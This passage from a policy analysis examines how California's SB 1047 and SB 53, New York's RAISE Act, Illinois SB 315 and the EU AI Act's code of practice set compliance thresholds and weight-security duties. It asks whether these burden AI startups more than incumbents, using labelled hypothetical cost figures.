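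Falling prices would have helped later entrants too. Suppose a training run costs $120 million this year and the price of computing then halves. A competitor could repeat the run for $60 million without being regulated under the bill. The R Street Institute and its allies made this point in a coalition letter against the bill, calling the result "nonsensical" because the first company would remain regulated while its competitor would not. This may be a good objection to the bill as a safety measure, but it undercuts the claim that the bill would have protected incumbents, because the later company has the advantage.

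The better argument is that frontier models keep getting more expensive to train. Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold per year. If the price of computing halved each year, the cost of keeping up would roughly double, and a startup spending $30 million on a model would pass the bill's $100 million threshold within two years. The bill would therefore have covered more and more of the startups that tried to reach the frontier, while exempting those that stayed behind it.

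The bill covered original training above 10²⁶ operations, and its lower threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The firm also counted at least three existing models above the lower threshold, but the three it named had used that much computing in their original training. It predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year.

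The firm also worried about the power to change the thresholds, a concern the final text only partly addressed. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold but not the dollar amounts, so it could not have extended the bill to an original model that cost less than $100 million. It could, however, have lowered the effective threshold for fine-tuning from about $30 million to $10 million. It would also have issued binding audit rules every year, and stricter rules would have raised costs for every company the bill covered.

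### How much would compliance have cost?

The critics' main economic argument concerned legal costs. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that large companies have "armies of lawyers" while startups must hire expensive outside counsel, so the bill would increase concentration in the AI market. Midha called the bill a "regressive tax" on innovation and "blatant regulatory capture". Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, also expected the ambiguous requirements to make developers spend heavily on lawyers and other help, and warned in another article that the bill would "impede market competition". NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), from the venture capital industry's association, also complained about vague standards and predicted that startups would leave the state.

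This fixed-cost argument is sound, but it applies only to companies above the threshold, and it needs an estimate of the cost. A coalition letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics, *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), called compliance "expensive and time-consuming" for many AI companies. Midha, Andreessen Horowitz and Wiener gave no estimate. Wiener argued instead that the large laboratories had already promised to do the required safety testing.

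A rough calculation suggests that the legal work alone would not have kept many companies out. If lawyers, auditors and paperwork cost $5 million a year (another invented figure), that would equal 5% of the cost of a $100 million training run and 0.5% of the cost of a $1 billion run. The burden is proportionally heavier for the smaller developer, but 5% is unlikely to stop a company that can already afford the computing. Engine (2024), an advocacy group for startups, opposed the bill but also described computing power as one of the main costs and barriers startups face. Strict security could have cost far more than the legal work, but it received much less attention.

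Amendments removed several of the costs and risks that critics had complained about:

- **Perjury:** Andreessen Horowitz objected that officers would have to certify uncertain risks under penalty of perjury. The final bill still required a senior officer's signature, but no longer under that penalty.
- **Regulator's fees:** Earlier versions set up a Frontier Model Division funded partly by fees on developers. The final version replaced it with a nine-member board and dropped the fees.
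- **Standard of care:** Developers originally had to give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe. The final text asked for "reasonable care", a more familiar legal standard.
- **Confidentiality:** The final text exempted safety protocols and audit reports from public records requests, which Andreessen Horowitz had feared competitors would use.

Midha had also asked whether the $100 million included salaries, data and earlier training runs. The final text counted only the cost of computing power, not salaries or data. It didn't say how to treat failed or preliminary runs, so a company near the threshold might still have needed a lawyer.

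### The effect on open-weight models

The bill could still have hurt startups below the threshold by discouraging larger companies from publishing their weights. This was the critics' best argument, because an exemption for small developers would not protect them from losing the free models they build on. In the entry condition, F would stay at zero, but K, the ordinary cost of entry, would rise.

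The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li gave two reasons to expect this. In *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm* (2024), she argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if someone could switch it off, and that developers would become defensive if they were liable for every misuse of their models. She conceded that academic models fell below the threshold, but said that more public investment could push them above it. She also said that students needed open-weight models to study. Li also had a stake in the industry through her startup, World Labs, which had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024).

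Organisations that publish or use open models had similar concerns. *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), a post from the research company Answer.AI, compared AI models to word processors and web browsers, whose makers cannot prevent all misuse. It argued that if makers were liable for that misuse, only big businesses could afford to make such tools. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* acknowledged that no open model had reached 10²⁶ operations, but warned that the bill would freeze open-source AI at its 2024 level. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face asked for responsibility to be "tailored and proportionate" in a joint letter that Mozilla (2024) published.

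The final text largely resolved the objection about shutdowns by requiring a developer to shut down only the copies it controlled. The objection about liability was harder to answer, because a developer could not release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or its derivatives would cause a catastrophe, and it had to consider how other people might modify the model after release. This rule would have been harder to satisfy for a company that published its weights, since it couldn't take them back, than for one that sold access through its own servers and could watch for misuse and block it.

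Wiener pointed out that people can already sue developers of any size if their models contribute to harm. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* accepted that the bill might discourage some releases, and argued that it should do so where the risks were real and unreasonable. The two sides therefore agreed more than they seemed to about what the bill would do. They disagreed about how dangerous future open models would be, and whether avoiding that danger justified the loss to people who would have used them.

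The cybersecurity duty also poses a smaller problem for developers that publish their weights. Publishing the weights authorises everyone to have them, but the developer can't then stop people from modifying them unsafely. The bill seems to have avoided this problem by limiting the duty to models the developer controls, although its wording could also mean that the limit applies only to modified copies.

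### Why large companies opposed the bill

Most of the evidence suggests that large developers did not welcome SB 1047, which would be surprising if the bill protected them from competition. Trade groups for the largest technology companies opposed the bill from its introduction in February 2024, months before startups joined in, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Government Technology reported that companies with open models, such as Meta, had raised concerns about the bill's effect on open-source AI.

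OpenAI also opposed the bill, even though Altman had asked Congress for stricter rules a year earlier. The company argued that national security risks were a matter for the federal government (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024). By May 2025, Altman was warning the Senate against ill-considered rules that would slow American AI down (Fortune, 2025).

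The thresholds help explain the opposition, because they put the cost on the largest companies and exempted most of their rivals. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* similarly argues that large companies fought the bill because it targeted them. It also notes that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which presented themselves as defenders of small companies, held stakes in OpenAI.

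This is good evidence that the largest developers did not write SB 1047 for their own benefit. It is weaker evidence about the bill's effects, because a company may oppose a rule that would help it, by mistake or because it fears lawsuits more than competitors. Some of the bill's best-known supporters, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had no obvious commercial reason to want protection from competition. Bengio (2024) called the bill a "positive and reasonable step" for both safety and long-term innovation.

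### The governor's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) mentions the risk of curtailing innovation, but not startups or the cost of compliance. Newsom's main objection was that the bill selected models by size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so regulating only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting.

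Newsom's first criticism was that the thresholds might miss companies with dangerous models, whereas the startups had feared that they would catch too many companies. A law that followed his reasoning would regulate a small company with a dangerous model, however little it had spent on training. That might be better for safety, but it would remove the thresholds that would have exempted most startups from SB 1047. Newsom did not insist on this change in SB 53, the narrower law he signed a year later, which also applies only to developers of very large models.

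## State laws that exempt smaller developers

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the successor to SB 1047, makes large AI developers publish how they protect their weights but lets them choose how much protection to provide. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. In all three states the main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so most startups pay little or nothing to comply.

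### Who has to comply

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), classifies developers by compute and revenue. A company is a "frontier developer" if it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same compute threshold as in SB 1047. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

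A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has light duties. When it releases a model, it must publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, which it can do in an ordinary model card (the information sheet that developers already publish with a model). It must report serious incidents within 15 days, and it may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks or retaliate against safety staff who raise concerns. The law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers.

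Startups that adapt other companies' models are mostly exempt. SB 53 appears to count only the computing power that a developer itself uses and, unlike SB 1047, sets no lower threshold for fine-tuning. In New York, companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

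Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) to define large developers by California's revenue test instead of by computing power. This helped any startup that trained expensive models but had little revenue. Illinois then copied the same thresholds in Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), which its governor signed in July 2026.

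| Law | Takes effect | Notable features |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety framework, model reports, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Registration with the state, incident reports within 72 hours, a new office that can write further rules |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audits a year later | Yearly audit by an independent outside body |

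No state seems to have published a full list of the developers its law covers, but several are clear:

- **OpenAI and Anthropic:** Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names both as companies that must register in New York, and the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names both for Illinois.
- **xAI:** The law firm Akerman lists it among the developers that must publish a framework in Illinois. Its Grok 3 model, released in February 2025, was the first to pass 10²⁶ operations, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026).
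- **Google:** It passes the revenue line many times over, and its latest Gemini models have almost certainly passed the compute threshold.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also exceed the revenue threshold, so each would take on the full duties with its first model above 10²⁶ operations. All these companies are incumbents in some sense, though xAI entered the AI market fairly recently.

### A published account of security

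Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten subjects. One is its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, so one company could describe measures close to RAND's SL2 while a competitor described SL4, and both would comply. Large developers must also explain how they take account of national and international standards, but the law doesn't specify which ones.

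Once a developer publishes its framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer breaks it. This gives companies a reason to promise little. Letting developers write their own rules also keeps the cost of compliance low, since a developer that would have spent $20 million on security anyway pays only to describe that work, review the description every year and keep it accurate.

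The penalties are small compared with the cost of strong security. In the hypothetical example above, 24 security staff cost $9.6 million a year. A developer that promised to employ them and then dismissed them would face a fine of at most $1 million for a single violation in California. Morrison Foerster reports that New York's limits are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million before the amendment. The fine for one violation wouldn't be enough to make the developer keep the team, though repeated violations could add up and customers might leave a company that had broken its promise.

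SB 53 also treats the theft of model weights as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and nobody was known to have been hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft itself. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours.

New York's original law was closer to SB 1047. It required a safety protocol with "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amendment brought the law closer to California's, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions and requirements in all three states as nearly identical. A developer can therefore probably describe how it secures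 its model weights in much the same way in each state.

To check whether that account is true, Illinois will require an outside auditor to examine each large developer every year from 2028 and report whether it substantially complied with the law's framework requirements. The audit adds a real cost but doesn't strengthen a weak security plan. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may impose confidentiality rules.

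In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A transparency requirement is also much less likely to keep competitors out than a required security level. But developers may still spend too little on security, because they count only their own losses. Requiring them to publish their security plans doesn't change that unless customers, investors or journalists punish companies for weak plans.

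### What "unreleased" means for open-weight developers

SB 53 doesn't define "unreleased", but it applies the word to weights, not models. When a company sells access to a model through its own servers, the model is on the market but the weights never leave the company. The natural reading is that the weights stay unreleased for as long as the company keeps them private. If releasing the model counted as releasing its weights, the framework could stop covering them on the day the model went on sale, even though they would still be worth stealing.

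A developer that publishes its model's weights no longer has to describe how it protects them, because anyone can download them. Until then, its framework must cover the weights, including those of partly trained and experimental versions. The framework must also cover any stronger models the developer keeps private.

Publishing probably saves less money than this suggests. If a developer spends six months training and testing each model before publishing it, and starts the next one immediately, it always has some unreleased weights and needs a security team all year. Publishing does let it avoid costs that grow with the number of users, such as the cost of limiting how much data leaves the servers running a secret model.

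Open-weight developers also have their own reason to prevent tampering before release. If a saboteur secretly altered the weights, everyone who downloaded them would get the altered version, and the developer couldn't recall the copies.

SB 53 dropped SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Large companies therefore have less reason to stop publishing weights, and startups that build on those weights are less likely to lose access to them. This change probably matters more for competition than anything in the cybersecurity clause.

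### Compute, revenue or research spending?

Ideally, a threshold would cover every developer with a dangerous model and exempt every developer that couldn't afford to comply, but no single measure does both.

| Test | What it measures | Who might escape it | Who might struggle with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The size of a training run | A developer of a small but highly capable model | A startup with one large model and no sales |
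| Revenue | Roughly, the ability to pay | A well-funded laboratory that sells little | A company with large sales and little profit |
| Research spending | The scale of a developer's work | A developer that gets strong results cheaply | A startup spending investors' money before it has customers |

The compute test is popular because developers can estimate how much compute a model will use before training begins. But the Center for Data Innovation says there is no strong technical basis for setting the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. It cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will have passed that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. SB 53 has no minimum training cost, so cheaper computing will bring developers with smaller budgets under the law, though the revenue threshold keeps most of them from taking on the full duties.

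*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should single out companies instead of models. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which improved by spending more computing power on each answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's training-compute threshold. If capability depends less on training compute than it used to, a test based on training compute will miss some highly capable models.

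The computing power used to train a model is also hard to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed runs, or the computing used to generate artificial training data. It is also unclear whether using a model that keeps learning after release counts as training it. States could answer these questions differently, and companies could exploit the gaps to stay just below the threshold. Regulators would then have to audit training records to determine which companies the law covers, which would add a compliance cost.

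Their more basic objection is that many risks come from the company rather than from any one model. A rule about the properties of one model would miss a developer's failure to vet its staff or protect a valuable research idea. They compare this with finance, where the law often regulates the institution because a mistake inside a bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight. This reasoning suits weight security particularly well, because most of what RAND asks for at SL3, such as background checks and limits on who can copy the weights, concerns how a company is run.

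They suggest a threshold based on annual spending on AI research or computing, for example $1 billion. They expect spending to change more slowly than technology, so legislators would have to update the threshold less often. A high enough threshold would also spare startups and reduce the pressure towards market concentration.

A company could try to avoid regulation by splitting its spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and SB 53 does this by counting affiliates' revenue. They admit they have no "very good answer" to the objection that dangerous capabilities might spread to companies well behind the frontier. That concern was also Newsom's main reason for vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 also states that smaller companies' models may pose significant risks in future and that more legislation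 may then be necessary.

The Center for Data Innovation would prefer a regularly updated federal definition based on what models can do. Such a definition would follow the danger more closely, but it could discourage testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a company might decide not to look for a dangerous capability if finding one would bring the company under the law.

SB 53 combines a compute test with a revenue test, similar to the hybrid designs that Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a sensible intermediate step. The revenue test has a clear advantage for competition because it limits fixed compliance costs as a share of revenue. If compliance costs F and the full duties begin at revenue T, no company with those duties pays more than F/T of its revenue. With F at $5 million and T at $500 million, the limit is 1%. Keeping the cost of a $25 million security requirement to no more than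 1% of revenue would require a threshold of $2.5 billion. A spending test similarly limits F relative to a developer's other costs, but a startup can spend billions before it has any revenue to pay for compliance.

### The cost of crossing the line

Under a revenue threshold, a small amount of growth can bring a large new cost. Suppose a frontier developer keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar of revenue as profit and can grow to $500 million in revenue without taking on the full duties. If those duties cost $5 million a year, growing to $515 million brings in $3 million of extra profit and leaves the company $2 million worse off than if it had stayed at $500 million. The extra profit doesn't cover the cost of the duties until revenue reaches $525 million.

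In general, if the company keeps a share m of extra revenue, growth past the line pays off only once revenue exceeds the line by F/m. The next table uses the invented security prices from the earlier example and assumes that the developer starts with no security programme. The last column shows how long revenue would take to grow from the line to the break-even point at 50% a year.

| What the law requires | Yearly cost | Break-even revenue | Time at 50% growth |
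|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework and legal work | $5 million | $525 million | 6 weeks |
| SL3 | $23.6 million | $618 million | 6 months |
| SL5 | $375 million | $2.4 billion | Nearly 4 years |

The existing laws belong in the first row. A company growing by 50% a year is unlikely to give up a major product to avoid six weeks of slightly lower profit. If its revenue for the year were about to reach $501 million, it might delay a few invoices until January, because the laws count revenue by calendar year. It might respond very differently to an SL5 requirement at the same threshold, by selling itself to a larger competitor that already had the facilities or by staying small on purpose.

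The best-known evidence that companies respond to size thresholds comes from France, where many labour rules apply once a firm has 50 employees, including duties to set up a works council, which represents staff, and to share profits with workers. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms between 1995 and 2007. They found a cluster of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop in the number just above it, because some productive firms stayed under the threshold when they would otherwise have grown.

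They estimated from the size of that distortion that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP if wages could not fully adjust and 1.3% if they could. In their model, workers lose most, large firms lose less, and small firms gain because wages fall. The French threshold therefore had nearly the opposite effect from the one critics of AI regulation fear, since it protected small firms from larger ones, though it also gave small firms a reason to stay small.

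AI developers may respond less strongly to a threshold than French firms do. Many French firms near the threshold grow slowly, and a firm with 49 employees can stay there for years. A fast-growing AI developer has more to lose by staying below the threshold, and if it keeps growing, the cost of compliance can sooner become small relative to its revenue. The French cost also resembles a tax that grows with every worker, whereas an AI framework costs roughly the same at $600 million in revenue as at $6 billion. The study is good evidence that thresholds change behaviour, but its 2.3% estimate does not show how large the effect would be in AI.

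### Phase-ins and graded duties

Legislators can make a threshold less abrupt by delaying the duties that come with crossing it. SB 53 does this to some extent by using the previous year's revenue, so the full duties don't apply to a company that passes $500 million in March until the next January. Illinois gives developers until 2028 to prepare their frameworks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A company that crosses the threshold later has 90 days before the audit duty begins, according to Wilson Sonsini.

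A longer delay would help a growing company much more. In the invented example, the fixed part of SL3 costs $14.6 million a year, which is 2.9% of revenue for a company at the $500 million line. If the company grew 50% a year for two years, its revenue would be $1.125 billion and the same cost would be 1.3%. It would also have had two years to hire its security team. But its weights might be poorly protected during those two years, and a single successful theft would be enough for it to lose control of them.

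Delaying a requirement can also give suppliers of compliance services time to enter the market. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, to give what the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. If a few auditors had to serve every developer at once, large laboratories could outbid smaller ones for their time. The final law dropped the audit requirement.

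Another option is to raise the duties gradually. If the $23.6 million cost of SL3 rose in a straight line between $500 million and $1 billion in revenue, each extra dollar of revenue would add less than 5 cents of compliance cost. The developer would still keep about 15 of its 20 cents of profit, so growth would always increase its profit. But security can't be added this smoothly, because some measures, such as an isolated room, can't be partly installed. A law could instead use steps, such as requiring SL2 at one revenue threshold and SL3 at a higher one. Each step would still create a cliff, but a smaller one.

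The three state laws already have tiers of this kind, since frontier developers below the revenue threshold have only the lighter duties. LawAI, a legal research organisation, recommended tiered requirements and exemptions alongside compute thresholds in its comments on the expert report that preceded SB 53.

### The well-funded challenger

Critics reply that a threshold spares small companies that were never going to compete with OpenAI but imposes the full cost on fast-growing companies that might. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), both on Andreessen Horowitz's staff, complained in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that state proposals such as those in California and New York require "complex, costly administrative processes". Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight* raises the related worry that large firms can handle the Illinois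 rules more easily than their smaller rivals can.

The critics are right that the same cost weighs more heavily on a smaller developer. A $5 million cost is 0.8% of revenue for a challenger with $600 million in sales and 0.05% for an incumbent with $10 billion. But a cost of 0.8% is unlikely to decide whether investors back a frontier developer. Meeting SL3 would cost the challenger in the cliff example about 4% of its revenue, and meeting SL5 would cost more than 60%. The critics' argument would be much stronger if a state kept the $500 million threshold but required developers to meet a demanding security standard instead of publishing a framework.

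The revenue test also exempts many of the challengers that critics worry about. Under SB 53, the frontier startup in the earlier example, with its $2 billion budget, has only the light duties until its revenue passes $500 million, whereas a test based on research spending would impose the full duties before it sold anything. The exemption weakens security, because the startup could hold some of the world's most valuable model weights without publishing any plan to protect them.

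That exemption does not cover a startup that belongs to a large company, because the law adds together the revenues of companies under common control. A startup that has a large company as an investor might need a lawyer to find out whether the investor controls it. The exemption could also shrink. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the thresholds every year, starting by January 2027, with the aim of applying the full duties to "well-resourced" developers. A startup with billions from investors fits that description even if it has no revenue. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists which companies to cover among the decisions California still has to make.

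Complying in three states could multiply the fixed cost, but the laws are similar, which limits the duplication. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) reports that the laws also let developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards. Reducing duplication would help smaller covered developers most, because they must spread the cost of separate filings over less revenue.

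Evidence on actual compliance costs can so far come only from California, since the other two laws take effect in January 2027. Early evidence suggests that the added cost has been modest for incumbents. According to SB 53, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Developments Today reports that Anthropic, which supported both SB 53 and the Illinois bill, described the Illinois requirements as similar to testing that leading companies already did. OpenAI has endorsed the shared framework as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState.

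These statements come from companies that had already paid to set up their safety programmes, so they may understate the cost for a newcomer writing its first framework. SB 53 requires yearly state reports on incidents, whistleblowers and possible changes to the thresholds, but not on compliance costs. The cost of the Illinois audits may be easier to measure, because developers will have to buy them from outside firms.

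## The European code of practice and its allowances for small firms

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to protect those models from theft, whatever the developers' revenue. Its compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws, so it covers far more potential challengers. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. The code's security rules don't apply to models weaker than one anyone can download, and this exemption matters more to most entrants than the code's allowances for small firms.

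### Which developers the Act covers

The strictest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes these as the most advanced models of their time and any others with an equivalent impact. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also place models below the threshold in the group.

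If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, as in the SB 1047 example, then 10²⁵ operations cost $10 million. The startup with a $200 million budget could pass the 10²⁵ threshold with 7% of its yearly computing budget.

The Act's obligations mostly don't apply to academic groups, because *Recital 109*, an explanatory note to the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes people who develop models for scientific research. Most startups that adapt other companies' models also avoid them. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider (the Act's word for a developer) only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

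The EU AI Act's Article 55 requires covered developers to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but doesn't define "adequate". The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce it from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duty began.

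In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment did not change the compute threshold, the cybersecurity duty or the enforcement date for advanced models.

The maximum fine is a larger share of revenue for small developers. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, it is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €50 million in revenue could therefore be fined up to 30% of it, while a company with more than €500 million could be fined at most 3%. For breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum for small companies is the lower of the two amounts, which would be €1.5 million for the company with €50 million in revenue. The 2026 amendment extended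 that protection to somewhat larger companies but not to fines on model developers. The Commission must still keep fines proportionate, so it is unlikely to impose the maximum on a startup for a minor failing.

### What the code says about security

The code's security rules appear in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. A developer that signs the code must first set a "security goal", which names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outside attackers not backed by a state, insiders, and any others the developer expects, given what its models can do now and will soon be able to do. It then adopts the code's listed measures:

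| Aim | Examples of measures | What the cost mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| General security | Multifactor login, phishing filters, software updates | Number of staff |
| Protecting copies of the weights | A register of every copy, encryption, restricted access to data centres | Number of copies and sites |
| Controlling access while the weights are in use | Security reviews of software, limits on output, checks on access rights every six months | Engineering, mostly fixed |
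| Stopping insiders | Background checks, training, isolating models from other systems | Number of staff with access |
| Checking that it works | Simulated attacks, rewards for finding flaws, a team that responds to alerts | Mostly fixed |

A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, for example because its computer systems are organised differently. It must justify the change in a report to the Commission's AI Office. It may also phase in the measures as its model becomes more capable. Both options should help a startup that can find a cheaper way to protect its weights.

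The code requires a security team but sets no minimum size. It therefore avoids the largest fixed cost in RAND's SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, which is a minimum of 24 security staff. In the earlier example, those staff cost the startup $9.6 million of its $18.6 million security bill. If five people were enough, the bill would fall to $11 million, reducing it from about 9% of the startup's budget to 5.5%.

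Another provision works against small developers. The code calls for regular outside security reviews if a company's own expertise is inadequate. A large laboratory with an experienced team may be able to check its own work, while a startup would have to pay an outside reviewer.

The code's rules on reporting thefts are also stricter than those in California's law. A developer must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days, even if no one has been hurt.

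Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it must show the Commission another adequate way to comply. The 2026 amendment confirms that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity" with the law, so a small company could pay for all the code's measures and still face an investigation.

### The exemption for weaker models

The code waives the entire security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model, since a thief could download the better one instead.

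Without this exemption, the low compute threshold could be a serious barrier. In the earlier example, the fixed cost of SL3 is $14.6 million a year, which is more than the entire training cost of a $10 million model. But such a model would probably be weaker than the best open-weight models, so the code would require no special protection for it. The Act's cybersecurity duty would still apply, although "adequate" protection presumably requires much less for a model that few people would want to steal.

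The exemption also extends automatically to more capable models as open-weight models improve, unlike a fixed compute threshold. But it depends on other companies continuing to publish their models. If the developers of the best open-weight models stopped, more challengers would build models that surpass the last published one and would have to pay for security.

The commitment doesn't explain how to compare models with different strengths. A startup's model might be better than every open-weight model at finding software flaws but worse at everything else. If being better at one task is enough to lose the exemption, many specialised developers above the compute threshold would have to comply. A startup that beats the best open-weight model overall loses the exemption just as it becomes a serious competitor, although it can phase in the measures.

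### The security level that disappeared

An earlier draft would have given developers much less freedom. The first draft, which the Commission published on 14 November 2024, tailored security measures to the developer's size and resources, according to a summary on Mondaq. A second draft followed in December. The Future of Life Institute's guide for small firms said the code would have separate performance indicators for them.

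The third draft, from March 2025, dropped the performance indicators and gave developers more room to choose their methods, as LexisNexis (2025) reported. But it required security of at least RAND's SL3, according to datenrecht.ch's *Take-Aways (AI)*. In *EU AI Act* (2025), Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, called some of the draft's choices concerning for smaller actors. It mainly objected to the risks that developers had to assess and to the weaker transparency rules, not to SL3.

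The final text, published on 10 July 2025, doesn't require any RAND level. It mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance developers can compare their security with. Every security goal must still cover attackers close to those SL3 is meant to stop, and several of the listed measures, such as background checks and limits on output, also appear in SL3. A developer therefore has to do much of what SL3 involves but can choose the scale.

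That freedom may shrink, because the code expects measures to be "appropriate", which can mean best practice or the state of the art. It defines best practice as what developers of these advanced models accept as best. If the largest laboratories adopt more expensive security, the Commission could start to expect it from all developers. SB 1047 would have created similar pressure by having courts compare developers' safety protocols.

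### What small companies are allowed to do differently

Samwald and colleagues say that simplified compliance should be possible for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and for "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category. The specific allowances are modest, and none of them reduces the required security:

| Duty | Allowance for SMEs and small mid-caps | Effect on the cost of security |
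|---|---|---|
| Report on each model | Less detail, if limited size and capacity make this necessary | Less paperwork about security |
| Oversight of risk | One board member may be responsible instead of a committee | Little or none |
| Outside testing and monitoring | May ask the AI Office for support or resources | None |
| Security measures | No allowance | None |

This makes sense for safety, since a model's value to a thief doesn't depend on its owner's size. But it means the code's help for small firms mostly reduces paperwork, which is probably a small part of the cost of protecting weights.

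Another exemption, available to firms of any size, favours incumbents. A developer can skip outside testing if its new model is similar to, or safer than, an earlier model that it knows in detail and that meets the code's conditions. Established laboratories can compare a new model with their own earlier ones, but a startup releasing its first model would need detailed information about another developer's model, including its weights. This affects the cost of safety testing more than the cost of security, but a new developer must pay for both.

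### Can a frontier developer be a small firm?

An SME has fewer than 250 employees and either no more than €50 million in revenue or no more than €43 million in assets. For a small mid-cap, the limits are 750 employees and either €150 million in revenue or €129 million in assets. The $200 million startup, with its 100 employees, would therefore be an SME until it had substantial sales. So would the larger frontier startup, which has a $2 billion budget but only 200 employees. If a larger company owned a quarter or more of either startup, the startup might have to count part of that company's staff and revenue as its own.

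A developer can therefore train a model far above the threshold and still qualify, but probably not for long. Mistral, a French company founded in 2023, is Europe's best-known challenger to the American laboratories. By September 2025, when it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, it already had several hundred employees, too many for an SME. It might still have qualified as a small mid-cap if its revenue was below €150 million, but investors who paid that price must have expected it to earn much more.

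Mistral could benefit more from the exemption for weaker models than from any allowance for its size. It also publishes the weights of many of its models, and the security commitment ends for each model once its weights are public.

Mistral has complained about the Act, though not specifically about security. In July 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined the heads of more than 40 European companies in asking the Commission to postpone the Act's main obligations, including those on general-purpose models, by two years. Mistral agreed to sign the code about a week later. The 2026 amendment granted much of the requested delay for high-risk systems but none for advanced models.

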